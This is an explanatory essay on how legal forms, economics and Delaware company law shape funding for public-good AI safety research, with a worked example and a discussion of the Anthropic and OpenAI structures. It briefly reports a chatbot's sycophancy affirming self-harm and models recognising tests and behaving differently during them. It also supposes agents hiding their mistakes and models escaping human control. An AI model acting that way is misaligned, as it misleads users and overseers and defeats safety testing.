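# Corporate forms and governance for public-good AI safety research

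## What is public-good safety research, and what forms can an organisation take?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. Companies, universities, charities and government institutes all do some. Some of this research improves a single product, and the customers who buy that product pay for it. Other research helps every developer and, indirectly, everyone the technology affects, most of whom will never pay for it. Such research needs a funder who will accept keeping only a small part of its value. An organisation's legal form affects whether it can be that funder, because the form determines who receives the profits, who appoints the people in charge, and who can take them to court if they abandon its stated purpose.

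Public-good safety research can fail in three ways. It may never happen, it may stay inside the company that paid for it, or it may reach the public but make no difference because nobody has the power to stop a company from acting against the findings. A legal form can help with one of these problems without helping with the other two.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) defines technical safety research as work that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. Its agenda, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has four areas: assessing risks, developing safer systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for the failures and misuse that still occur. The boundary with AI ethics is blurry. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026)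 compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences. It found that the ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers mostly focused on anticipating risks from what AI systems can do. Both sets of papers covered concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

### Three pieces of research

A company can profit from making its own chatbot more reliable. One common fault is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say. Bengio and colleagues recount that in April 2025 OpenAI's tests reportedly missed excessive sycophancy in its model GPT-4o, which went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Fixing this fault improves the company's product and gives its users better answers. Bengio and colleagues also describe worries about reliability and security as leading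 bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight, so companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to address them.

Developers train large models on data instead of writing them line by line, so even the people who built a model often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining the model's internal workings. Suppose a team publishes a way to detect, from a model's internal activity, that it is about to give a false answer that contradicts information it has. Every other developer, and any academic with a model to study, can try the method straight away. The team's employer benefits too, as one user among many.

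The last example is a public test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack unaided. Frontier models have already surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols, according to research that Bengio and colleagues cite. Governments and rival developers can both use such a test. The people who benefit most are those who would have been victims of an attack, and they will never hear of the test. The developer whose model is tested may well be worse off, since a bad result can delay the release of a system that cost billions of dollars.

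### Public goods and positive externalities

Economists define a public good as something one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which people who have not paid cannot easily be excluded. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives a stable climate as an example. An oil reserve has neither property, which makes it a private good. It is hard to stop people from catching ocean fish, but each catch leaves fewer for others. Academic journals are a club good because any number of people can read the same article, but the publisher can exclude anyone without a subscription.

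Under this scheme, the sycophancy repair is a club good. The company could give everybody its technique without losing the use of it, but it can also keep the technique in-house and charge for the chatbot. The interpretability method starts out in the same position and becomes a public good when the team publishes it, so whether research is public depends partly on a decision to share it. Blomquist and colleagues think safety knowledge tends to spread anyway. They argue that intellectual property can hold an advance back for a while, but researchers tend to post papers and code openly, and the advance ends up influencing everyone's practice. This argument relies on current publishing habits, which companies could change. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that some safety techniques make models more capable, which gives the owner a reason to keep them secret.

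Public tests are a slightly unusual public good because they become less useful over time. Developers game benchmarks, or their models become too capable for the benchmarks to measure. Some recent models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so somebody has to keep paying for new tests.

The inputs to all this work are private goods. Computing power, research money and skilled people are scarce, and whoever has them can keep others from using them. The funder therefore pays for these inputs to produce something that others can use for free.

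A positive externality is a benefit that an activity gives to people who neither carry it out nor pay for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the idea when explaining its own governance, citing the wider benefits of education and of corporate research that benefits a whole industry. The concept overlaps with that of a public good, but it describes a gap between who pays and who gains rather than the thing produced. That gap can be large or small. Even the sycophancy repair has some externality, since a user's family is better off if the chatbot stops encouraging self-harm. Nearly all of the benefit of the public test is external.

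Appropriability is the share of an activity's value that the organisation paying for it can keep. If a method is worth $100 million to the world and $5 million to the lab that developed it, its appropriability is 5%. For the choice of legal form, basic safety research means research into how AI systems behave and how to make them safe. It produces results that are useful to many developers and hard to sell. The interpretability method and the public test are both examples. Blomquist and colleagues warn that markets may supply too little of this research, because the company bears the costs while many others share the benefits.

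Bengio and colleagues are more hopeful about sharing. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which exchange safety information even though they compete for every order, and think developers could share a good deal without losing much competitive advantage. This seems right for results that already exist, but it leaves open who pays to produce them.

### Who runs a company

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law is the usual reference point. In a Delaware company, shareholders (American lawyers say "stockholders") elect a board of directors, which chooses the chief executive. The chief executive and the other managers hire the staff and run the company from day to day.

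Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. The legal textbook Open Casebook states that shareholders do not run the business. A shareholder who wants more interpretability research cannot order it, but can vote for different directors, sell the shares or, in some circumstances, sue.

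Those powers still give shareholders considerable influence. As Anthropic observed, only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors partly in shares, so all the usual pressures on a board favour shareholders' financial interests. How far the law itself requires boards to favour those interests is disputed.

The law does clearly impose a fiduciary duty, which is a director's legal duty of care and loyalty to the organisation and to those it is run for. In a Delaware company, that means the corporation and its shareholders. Loyalty means putting their interests ahead of the director's own. Care means making decisions on proper information. Open Casebook's *Introduction to Fiduciary Duties* (2024) stresses that the standard is "informed" and not "correct", so a board can make a bad decision in good faith without breaching its duty. Under the business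 judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without conflicts of interest. The state's own guide, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, presents this deference as a central feature of its system. The rule will usually protect a board from legal challenges by shareholders whether it spends heavily on safety research or decides against it, provided it discussed the decision properly.

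A share normally carries two rights: a cash-flow right to a share of profits, and a control right to choose directors or decide other matters. In a simple company, someone with a tenth of the shares gets a tenth of the dividends and a tenth of the votes. But a company can separate these rights by issuing several classes of share. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, describes Class N shares, which belong mainly to business partners and carry the same claim on profits as the shares on offer to the public but almost no votes. It also describes Class T shares, which carry no claim on profits but let their holder elect a majority of the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale.

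Splitting the bundle lets a company raise money from investors while leaving control with someone else. The controller can be a founder who simply wants to stay in charge, or a mission guardian. A mission guardian is a person or body, not chosen by investors, with the power to put the company's mission above investors' wishes.

### Five legal forms

The shareholders of an ordinary corporation control it and receive its profits. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors often choose their own successors. Many nonprofits earn a surplus, but the nondistribution constraint bars them from paying it out to the people who control them.

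A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Apart from a few reporting rules, it otherwise works like any other corporation. Its shareholders elect the board unless the charter gives that power to someone else.

The other two forms add a mission guardian. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as having the same basic structure, in which a controlling mission body sits above a PBC. OpenAI's mission body is a nonprofit, and Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which is run to achieve a purpose and not to benefit named people. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust's design as outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the company chose the first trustees and that the trustees then choose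 their successors, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do.

| Form | Who may receive the surplus? | Who picks the board? | Who can sue over the mission? | Can it sell shares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders | Nobody, as a rule; shareholders can sue over fiduciary duties | Yes |
| Nonprofit | Nobody who controls it; the money stays with the purpose | Usually the existing directors, sometimes members | Mainly the state attorney general | No |
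| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Yes |
| Company controlled by a nonprofit | Shareholders, including the nonprofit if it holds shares with cash-flow rights | The nonprofit | The attorney general, over the nonprofit; shareholders with a large enough stake, if the company is a PBC | Yes, as long as the nonprofit keeps control |
| Company whose board is chosen by a trust (Anthropic's version) | Shareholders, but not the trust | The trust picks a majority; other shareholders pick the rest | Shareholders with a large enough stake; the company and large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust | Yes |

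The public has almost no power to sue, as the column on lawsuits shows. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, and only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance competing interests. Those shareholders must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a company like Anthropic, which The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) described as set to become the most valuable PBC, $2 million is a tiny stake, and many investment funds would hold at least that much. It is less clear whether a fund would sue to make a company spend more on safety.

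The trust has a similar gap. Its purpose includes the interests of people outside the company, but the parties that Morley and colleagues name as able to enforce it are the company and its bigger, longer-term shareholders, whose decisions the trustees are there to check. Shareholders also have what critics call a kill switch, which lets investors, usually by a large majority, end a mission guardian's authority. In Anthropic's original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement.

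A nonprofit avoids that problem because it has no investors. But it cannot sell shares to raise money, so it depends on donations, grants, loans and whatever it can earn.

### Three kinds of organisation

Legal form is only half of the description, because organisations with the same form can stand in very different relations to the technology.

Independent research bodies study AI without selling a frontier model. Examples include Palisade Research and LawZero, two nonprofits with people among the contributors to the Singapore agenda. Outside researchers can reach conclusions that are awkward for a developer. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and decided that the results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend), because the model so often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic itself published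 this finding, which Bengio and colleagues cite. But outsiders depend on developers for access, and the Singapore agenda describes a gap between the secure access that is technically possible and what developers have put in place.

Some start-ups sell safety tools and services, such as testing, monitoring, certification or software that blocks harmful outputs. A bank about to buy an AI system, for example, has good reason to pay for a report on whether it works. Because these start-ups can capture much of the value of their work, an ordinary company with ordinary investors suits them. The likely drawback is that customers pay to solve the problems they have now. A business will buy protection against hidden instructions that hijack its AI agent, but is much less likely to pay for research on whether a future model could escape human control.

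A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. Some of these labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also state a safety mission. Anthropic argues that it can only do effective safety research by building frontier models, and that commercial success helps to pay for them. The company has an obvious interest in believing this, though outside researchers do have trouble getting access, which lends the argument some support. When a lab's research uncovers a problem, the managers who receive the warning also have a product to ship. Bengio and colleagues write that they might escalate the problem quickly or play it down to focus on other priorities. Audits of how AI companies handle such warnings are still uncommon. Independent researchers don't face this commercial pressure, but they have no authority to delay a release.

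## Why might a profit-seeking company do too little basic safety research?

Economists worked out most of the answer around 1960, when they asked why companies did so little basic science. Their argument applies to any knowledge that costs a lot to produce and little to copy, and basic safety research fits that description fairly well. But companies do have reasons to do basic research, and some kinds of safety work pay for themselves.

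### Nelson and Arrow's argument

In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson compared two tests for funding a research project. Society should fund the project if the benefits to everyone exceed the cost, whereas a company will fund it if the benefits to the company exceed the cost. The tests agree when the company can collect the full value of the result, as it roughly can when its engineers set out to improve a particular product. A company can't collect the full value of basic research, so it may reject projects that society should fund. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, reached the same conclusion. Between them, the two papers rely on three premises: others can benefit from research without paying for it, the returns are uncertain, and it is hard to sell information without giving it away.

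Spillovers come from the ordinary use of knowledge. Arrow observed that a company can hardly use a discovery productively without revealing part of it, and that employees take what they know to their next job. Patents only partly prevent this. If an inventor's tests show that a certain metal resists high heat, the inventor could perhaps charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose. But another inventor may hear the news and test chemically related metals, and would then owe the first inventor something, as would anyone who benefits from the results. No patent office could keep track of all these payments. The problem is worst for basic research, because it is mainly used in other people's research. An AI lab that worked out how models represent false statements internally would mostly be helping other researchers make their own discoveries.

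Nelson assumed in 1959 that nobody could patent a law of nature or a description of a natural phenomenon. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, admitted this was wrong, since inventors had by then patented purified proteins, isolated genes and similar discoveries. He did not welcome these patents, because some holders had used them to keep competing researchers out. Arrow had already described the general problem. A finding costs almost nothing to pass on, so everyone who could use it should have it free, but then nobody has a financial reason to produce it. A company can get that financial reason by charging for the finding, but the more successfully it does so, the fewer people use the finding.

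The returns on basic research are uncertain because it often produces useful results nobody planned. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera. The chickens recovered and later survived a fresh culture that should have killed them, so Pasteur dropped the original experiment to find out why. A sensible manager therefore keeps the goals of basic research loose, which makes it hard to promise investors a return. A company also can't easily insure against failure, because insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. Arrow thought large corporations could partly act as their own insurers by running many small projects. Nelson emphasized breadth more than size, because a company with many different products is more likely to have a use for whatever it discovers. Even then, any profits may take many years to arrive.

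A company that cannot use a finding itself might try to sell it, but a buyer cannot tell what the information is worth before seeing it and has no need to pay for it afterwards. For example, if one AI lab offered to sell another a warning that a popular training method teaches models to deceive, describing the warning well enough to justify the price would give most of it away. Arrow suggested that buyers may base their offers on the average value of similar information in the past, in which case they will offer too little for an exceptional finding. A buyer can also reproduce the information at almost no cost and undercut the seller.

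Arrow concluded that private companies would spend too little on research, especially basic research, and that the government or some other body "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria" would need to finance it. His argument applies to any organisation that considers only its own returns, whether or not it has shareholders. Company law leaves directors a good deal of freedom to consider other things, so a company could avoid this underspending if the people in control wanted it to.

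Another reason Nelson preferred universities and public laboratories is that they are much more inclined to publish their findings. This reason would apply even to research that a company was willing to pay for.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety method costs $10 million to develop. It is worth $6 million to each of five developers and another $50 million to everyone else, because it prevents accidents and misuse. Its social value is 5 × $6 million + $50 million = $80 million, eight times its cost. But a developer deciding alone would not develop it, because it would spend $10 million to gain $6 million.

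Publishing the method can change whether the project is profitable. Suppose publication helps the developer attract good researchers and gain the trust of customers and regulators, and this is worth 5. The developer's return then rises to 11, and the project is profitable. If publication also helps rivals compete, which costs the developer 3, the return falls to 8 and the project is no longer profitable.

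In general, let *c* be the cost, *v* the value of the method in the developer's own products, *b* the benefit to the developer from publishing, and *r* the loss from helping rivals. A developer that intends to publish will fund the work if

*v* + *b* − *r* > *c*.

With *n* developers, and a value of *E* to everyone else, society gains from the work if

*nv* + *E* > *c*.

Companies will leave undone any project that meets the second condition and fails the first. (The social sum leaves out *b* and *r* on the rough assumption that they cancel out across the industry: a researcher whom one lab hires is a researcher whom another lab loses.)

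A developer can also keep the method secret, in which case it compares *v* with *c*. Once it has the method, it will publish if *b* exceeds *r*. A developer's willingness to pay for research can therefore differ from its willingness to share it. With *b* at 5 and *r* at 3, a developer that already had the method would publish it, but would not pay to develop it. If the method were worth 12 in the developer's own products and publishing it brought in only 1, the developer would do the research and keep the method secret.

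Uncertainty further weakens the incentive to fund the research. If the method has only a 50% chance of working, the developer's expected return falls from 11 to 5.5, which is less than the cost of 10, so it will decline. The expected benefit to society is 40, still four times the cost.

When the developer's return is 8, any grant over 2 would change its decision, so a charity or government could obtain 80 of value for slightly more than 2. In practice, the funder doesn't know *v*, *b* or *r*, and the company has a reason to understate its own benefits.

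The five developers could also split the cost, each paying 2 and receiving 6. Such arrangements are hard to start because each developer would do better still by staying out while the other four paid 2.5 each. Nelson saw cooperative industry laboratories as one answer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a compulsory version. If the law made AI companies insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, it would in effect push them into a joint venture on safety research. Even a joint venture would count only the 30 that the developers gain and ignore the 50 that goes to everyone else, so it would turn down a project that cost 40 although the project was worth 80.

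A merger of all five developers would, in theory, have the same effect. But Arrow was sceptical of monopoly because a monopolist that invents something partly replaces profits it was already earning. If a monopolist's profits are *P* before a drastic cost-cutting invention and *P*′ afterwards, it gains only *P*′ − *P*, while an inventor who licenses the same invention to a competitive industry can earn the whole of *P*′. Arrow conceded that a monopolist might find it easier to keep the value of its discoveries. Nelson viewed monopolists more favourably because they can hold a finding until it becomes useful.

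### How large is the gap in practice?

Measuring the gap is difficult because one company's research affects others in two opposite ways. Companies with similar technology can learn from it, while companies that sell to the same customers may lose business. If the lost business mattered more, companies might be doing too much research. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects in data on American firms. They used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research and development to identify what the spending caused. They found that learning was the larger effect and that the returns to society were at least twice the returns to the firm.

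Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. They treated firms as technologically close if they held patents in the same classes, and as competitors if they sold in the same industries. They estimated that the marginal return, or the return on a little extra spending, was 57.7% for society and 13.6% for the firm. The ratio had risen from about 3 to about 4.

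These estimates may be too high. Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022), in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, object that the usual method treats all diffusion of knowledge as accidental, when firms often license their technology and get paid for it. The gap between private and social returns narrows when they account for licensing. The University of Groningen's summary of the study (2022) reports that gains from trading technology made up about 10% of total revenue in the sample. This correction seems to matter less for basic safety research, which is by definition hard to sell.

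Other studies estimate returns for the economy as a whole. Clancy (2025), in *May 2025 Updates*, compares a baseline estimate of 67% for all R&D, public and private, with estimates of 140–210% for government R&D outside defence. We would expect this gap if governments fund valuable work that companies leave undone, but it could have other explanations. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), there is still little consensus on the size of the benefits or on how to measure spillovers.

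These numbers don't carry over directly to AI safety. They mostly measure economic output, so they would miss the value of preventing a disaster. The company figures also mostly cover development. American businesses spent about a fifth of their R&D money on research in 2018, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). Arrow expected the shortfall to be larger for more basic work, so the shortfall in basic safety research is probably larger than these averages, but nobody seems to have measured it.

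There is better evidence on how companies react when rivals use their science. In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (2020, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021), Arora, Belenzon and Sheer studied 3,807 listed American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. They matched about 800,000 scientific papers by company scientists to the patents that cited them. They counted citations in a company's own patents as internal use and citations in other companies' patents as use by rivals, which they weighted more heavily the more the two companies' markets overlapped.

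Companies had a higher stock market value when they used their own science and a lower one when rivals used it. In the estimates that used tax credits to isolate the effect of rivals, each extra citation by a rival was associated with about 0.21 fewer papers from the company, and each extra internal citation with about 0.33 more. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved causation, but these patterns fit the condition *v* + *b* − *r* > *c*, in which a larger *v* favors more research and a larger *r* favors less.

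A well-known example is Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, one of the most innovative corporate laboratories of the 1970s. Many of its discoveries ended up helping other companies, such as Apple, Microsoft and 3Com. Inventions closer to Xerox's main business, such as the laser printer, repaid the investment, at least for a time.

Much of the outside use in this study probably did little harm to the companies that published the research. Firms with at least one cited paper received an average of 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents, but only 3.1 after adjusting for market overlap. Outside use may hurt frontier labs more, since they sell similar products to the same customers. Competition over science also seems to have increased. Patents were about equally likely to cite a company's own research and its rivals' research in 1990, but twice as likely to cite rivals' research by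 2015, according to the American Economic Association's note.

### Why companies do basic research anyway

American businesses funded about $85 billion of basic and applied research in 2017, which Arora and colleagues put at 43% of all research in the country. This is hard to explain by Nelson and Arrow's argument alone, which would suggest that companies do hardly any basic research.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg took up this puzzle in 1990. According to Arora and colleagues, he answered that research often produced something the company could sell, and that even when it didn't, it helped the company use academic science. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal had developed the second idea in 1989, using the term absorptive capacity for a company's ability to recognise and use what others have discovered. For example, a lab that employs no interpretability researchers may read about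 a new method and not know how to apply it to its own models. In the worked example, the method would then be worth 6 only to developers that had already done some research of their own, which gives each developer a reason to do some.

Later evidence partly supports this. In the manufacturing study, companies were worth more when their competitors had published more papers, and less when their competitors had taken out more patents. Companies seem to benefit from reading each other's research, so each would like the others to publish, even if it would prefer not to publish itself.

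Papers alone may not achieve much, however. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that people trained at universities helped companies to innovate, while advances in abstract knowledge had little or no effect on corporate R&D. This finding weakens Nelson and Arrow's spillover premise, because rivals can't easily take knowledge they struggle to absorb. It also suggests that whoever funds public safety research should pay for training and usable software as well as papers.

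Another benefit comes through hiring. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Scott Stern, 2004) compared job offers that the same biologists had received and found that offers letting them do and publish science tended to pay less. Comparing offers across different scientists could hide this trade-off, because the best scientists may be offered both more freedom and more money. An AI lab that let its researchers publish could hire them for less, or attract better ones for the same salary. This benefit is part of *b*, and the lab gets it only if it actually allows publication. However, the papers researchers most want to write may not be the ones that would do the most for public safety.

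A good scientific reputation may also impress investors, customers and regulators. Arora and colleagues found that a company's market value fell when rivals cited its papers. If reputation were the main reason for corporate research, the value should have risen, since the citations would confirm that the company's work was good. Reputation may still matter, but for the average manufacturer it didn't make up for the help given to competitors. Frontier labs could be an exception because they compete so hard for a small number of researchers. One could check publication records to see whether the labs with safety missions in fact produce and share more.

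Companies also have more reason to do research when universities can't. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues argue in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* that corporate research began in the 1920s to compensate for American universities, which then lagged behind the scientific frontier. The situation in AI is fairly similar, because academics often lack access to the most capable models and the computing power to study them, while frontier labs have both.

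*Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) argues that research should start in universities and move to companies at a later stage. In its model, a project must pass through several stages before it earns anything. A university lets scientists choose their own problems. They value this freedom and accept lower pay for it, but they may choose to work on something other than the project. A company can tell scientists what to work on, but has to pay them more. At an early stage, the final payoff is remote and the project could still fail at many later steps, so the saving on pay outweighs the loss if a scientist works on something else. Near the end, one more success brings in most of the value, so it is worth paying extra to keep everyone on the project.

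In AI safety, this would mean that academics look for new ways to read a model's internal activity, and developers do the engineering needed to run those methods on a commercial product. The argument depends on academics having what they need to do the early work, and for research on frontier models they often don't. It also concerns who chooses the research problems rather than who owns the organisation, since a company can give its scientists academic freedom and a nonprofit can run a tightly managed project.

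### Which safety research can pay for itself?

A company can capture much more of the value of some kinds of AI safety research than of others. The rough ordering below is based on who benefits from the research and whether any of them are likely to pay for it.

| Research | Who mainly gains | How much the developer can probably keep |
|---|---|---|
| Making a product more accurate and reliable | Its users | A lot, because they will pay for a better product |
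| Protecting AI agents from hijacking | Businesses that use agents | A lot, as part of the product or as a separate service |
| Testing its own model for dangerous abilities | The public, and the developer if it avoids a scandal or a lawsuit | Some |
| Interpretability | Developers and researchers everywhere | A little if it publishes; more if it keeps a useful method secret |
| Public tests for dangerous abilities | Governments, rivals and potential victims | Very little |
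| Finding out whether future models could escape human control | Almost everyone, mostly in the future | Very little until the problem affects customers |

The companies best placed to do the research near the top of the table may still underfund it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one developer provides a language model to several competing firms, which build products with it. Competition generally pushes those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But the developer may spend too little, because it isn't fully paid for the value its safety work creates further down the chain. This is a problem because only the developer can change how it trains the underlying model.

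The problem gets worse when the people harmed are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It gives the example of AI-generated sexual images made without the subject's consent. The victim may never have bought anything from the company whose model was used to make them. A company that spends heavily on preventing such harms may also fall behind competitors that put speed first.

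Public tests are probably the clearest case of research whose value a developer mostly can't capture, and the problem grows as models improve. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a valid test becomes more valuable as the stakes rise, but also more expensive to keep up to date. A developer that captures only a small share of the value will therefore find the work less attractive as it becomes more important.

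*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reaches a similar conclusion about exploratory safety research in general. This research tends to have large upfront costs, and it mostly produces ideas and algorithms, which spill over more easily than physical assets.

Research can also move up the table over time, as future problems become present ones. If AI agents started hiding their mistakes from the businesses that use them, some of the research on AI escaping human control would become a product feature. Those businesses would then pay for a solution, though perhaps later than one would like. But customers would get no such warning of a problem whose first serious failure was a catastrophe.

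### Research that also makes models more capable

Some safety research makes models more capable as well as safer. A well-known example is training models on human ratings of their answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the technique partly to get AI systems to do what people want, and it later helped turn raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for.

A developer is more likely to do safety research that it can earn money from, but it may keep that research secret for the same reason. If the research speeds up the development of dangerous abilities, the public may not want it at all.

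In the worked example, suppose the method is worth 12 to each developer because it also improves their products. A single developer will now pay the cost of 10. The five developers gain 60 in total if they all have the method, and the safety benefit to everyone else is still 50. If faster progress causes 40 of harm to the public, the method has a social value of 70, well above its cost. If it causes 120 of harm, the social value is −10. The developer will fund the research in both cases, because most of the harm falls on other people. In the second case, the market produces too much of something that people call safety research, which is the opposite of Nelson and Arrow's conclusion.

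This also makes secrecy harder to judge. A lab that withholds a method may be right that publishing it would help reckless competitors, but it would have a commercial motive for withholding it either way. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason was decisive. A lab can sometimes publish only part of the work, such as a test that reveals deceptive behaviour, and keep back the training technique it discovered along the way. Partial publication is less useful for a method like training on human ratings, where the same step makes the model both better behaved and easier to sell.

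## Does company law make directors put shareholders first?

In principle, Delaware law requires directors of an ordinary corporation to try to increase its long-term value for shareholders, and lets them help other people only as a way of doing that. But judges rarely check whether a particular decision meets this standard, which leaves boards a lot of freedom. A board that wants to pay for basic safety research therefore has little to fear from lawsuits. Investors are a greater threat, because they can vote directors out or sell their shares to a bidder with other plans.

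Executives sometimes confuse the legal duty with the market pressure. Martin Shkreli, then chief executive of the drug company Turing, raised the price of Daraprim fifty-fold and reportedly said that Delaware law required him to get shareholders the largest possible return. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) think he was wrong. Turing could have left the price unchanged to protect its reputation, and a shareholder who sued over that decision would have had little chance of winning.

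### What the courts have required

The most famous statement of the rule is *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), decided by the Michigan Supreme Court. In 1916 Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends because he wanted to expand the Ford Motor Company and sell its cars more cheaply. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit, and that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not replace it with another. It ordered Ford to pay a dividend of about $19 million but let the company go ahead with its new factory, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

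That decision does not bind Delaware's courts, but they have reached a similar position. The most thorough recent account is *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a ruling of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most big American company disputes. Under that ruling, directors can consider employees, customers and society only as a means to long-term value for shareholders.

The rule is strictest when a company is for sale. In 1985 the board of Revlon, a cosmetics company, tried to avoid a takeover by Pantry Pride by agreeing to sell to a private equity firm, partly because that firm promised to support the price of notes Revlon had issued. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986) that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty, because once they had decided to sell the company, they had to get shareholders the best price. Under this rule,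 the directors of an ordinary corporation being sold for cash could not choose a lower bid on the grounds that the bidder had promised to keep the safety team.

*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) concerned craigslist, a website that let most people advertise for free. Its two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, wanted to preserve its culture of public service even after their deaths. eBay owned 28% of the company and had launched a competing site. To keep eBay from gaining more influence, the two men adopted a poison pill, which makes it ruinously expensive for an unwelcome investor to increase its stake. The Court of Chancery struck it down. The judge admired what craigslist did for its users, but held that the owners had chosen a for-profit form and could not use a poison pill to defend an openly stated policy of not maximising shareholders' returns. The ruling did not require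 craigslist to charge for more of its advertisements.

Ford and the owners of craigslist both said plainly that they were not trying to make as much money as possible. They would have been much harder to sue if they had given a business reason for the same policies.

### How much unprofitable research could a board fund?

Delaware judges distinguish what directors ought to do from the test a court later applies to their decisions. Where the business judgment rule applies, the court asks only whether directors could rationally have thought their decision served shareholders.

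A board might fund the safety method that costs $10 million to develop and returns $8 million to a developer that publishes it. If the board called this a gift to humanity at shareholders' expense, it would be inviting a lawsuit. But nobody knows these returns in advance. If the board discussed the project properly and concluded that it would attract researchers, reassure regulators and make a ruinous accident less likely, a court would almost certainly leave the decision alone. Delaware courts have even allowed corporations to give money to charity on the ground that the gift might help the business. Laster adds that a company whose actions consistently harm the wider economy may become a pariah, which also hurts its shareholders.

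Hart and Zingales describe the protection as effective unless directors enrich themselves or say explicitly that they are not maximising value. The amount spent also matters, since a board could not give away most of the company's money and justify it as a recruitment expense. Basic safety research at a large company is unlikely to cost anywhere near that much.

Lawyers disagree about whether directors need a business reason to avoid harming outsiders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a commentary on Laster's ruling, argues that a board may do so simply because it wants to, as long as shareholders go along with it. The commentary agrees with Laster that courts cannot compel directors to reduce such harm, but argues that he went too far in insisting that directors think only about their own company. The disagreement probably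 matters little in practice, because a competent lawyer can nearly always find a long-term business reason for safety research.

The same freedom protects a board that keeps its safety findings secret, but not one that knowingly breaks the law, even if the profits would exceed the fine. A statute requiring developers to test their models before release would therefore bind directors in a way that their general duty to shareholders does not.

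### Friedman's case for profit, and a reply

Whether directors *should* put shareholders first is a separate question. The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known argument that they should, in a 1970 *New York Times Magazine* essay. He argued that an executive works for the company's owners and should do what they want, which is generally to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who gives profits to a good cause is spending other people's money. Shareholders who support the cause can donate their own dividends, and the rest can keep theirs. Friedman thought governments should deal with the harm that companies do to outsiders.

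Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman that companies should serve their shareholders, but think it is a mistake to assume shareholders want only money. Many people buy electric cars or free-range chicken partly for ethical reasons. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 worth of pollution would presumably want a company they partly own to do the same.

Friedman could reply that the company should make the money and let its shareholders clean up the pollution. This works only if shareholders can undo the harm for about as much as the company earned by causing it. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders could spend the profits on campaigning for gun control, but it might be far more effective for Walmart to stop selling the magazines. Hart and Zingales think Friedman was right about corporate gifts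 to charity, because a shareholder's cheque does as much good as the company's.

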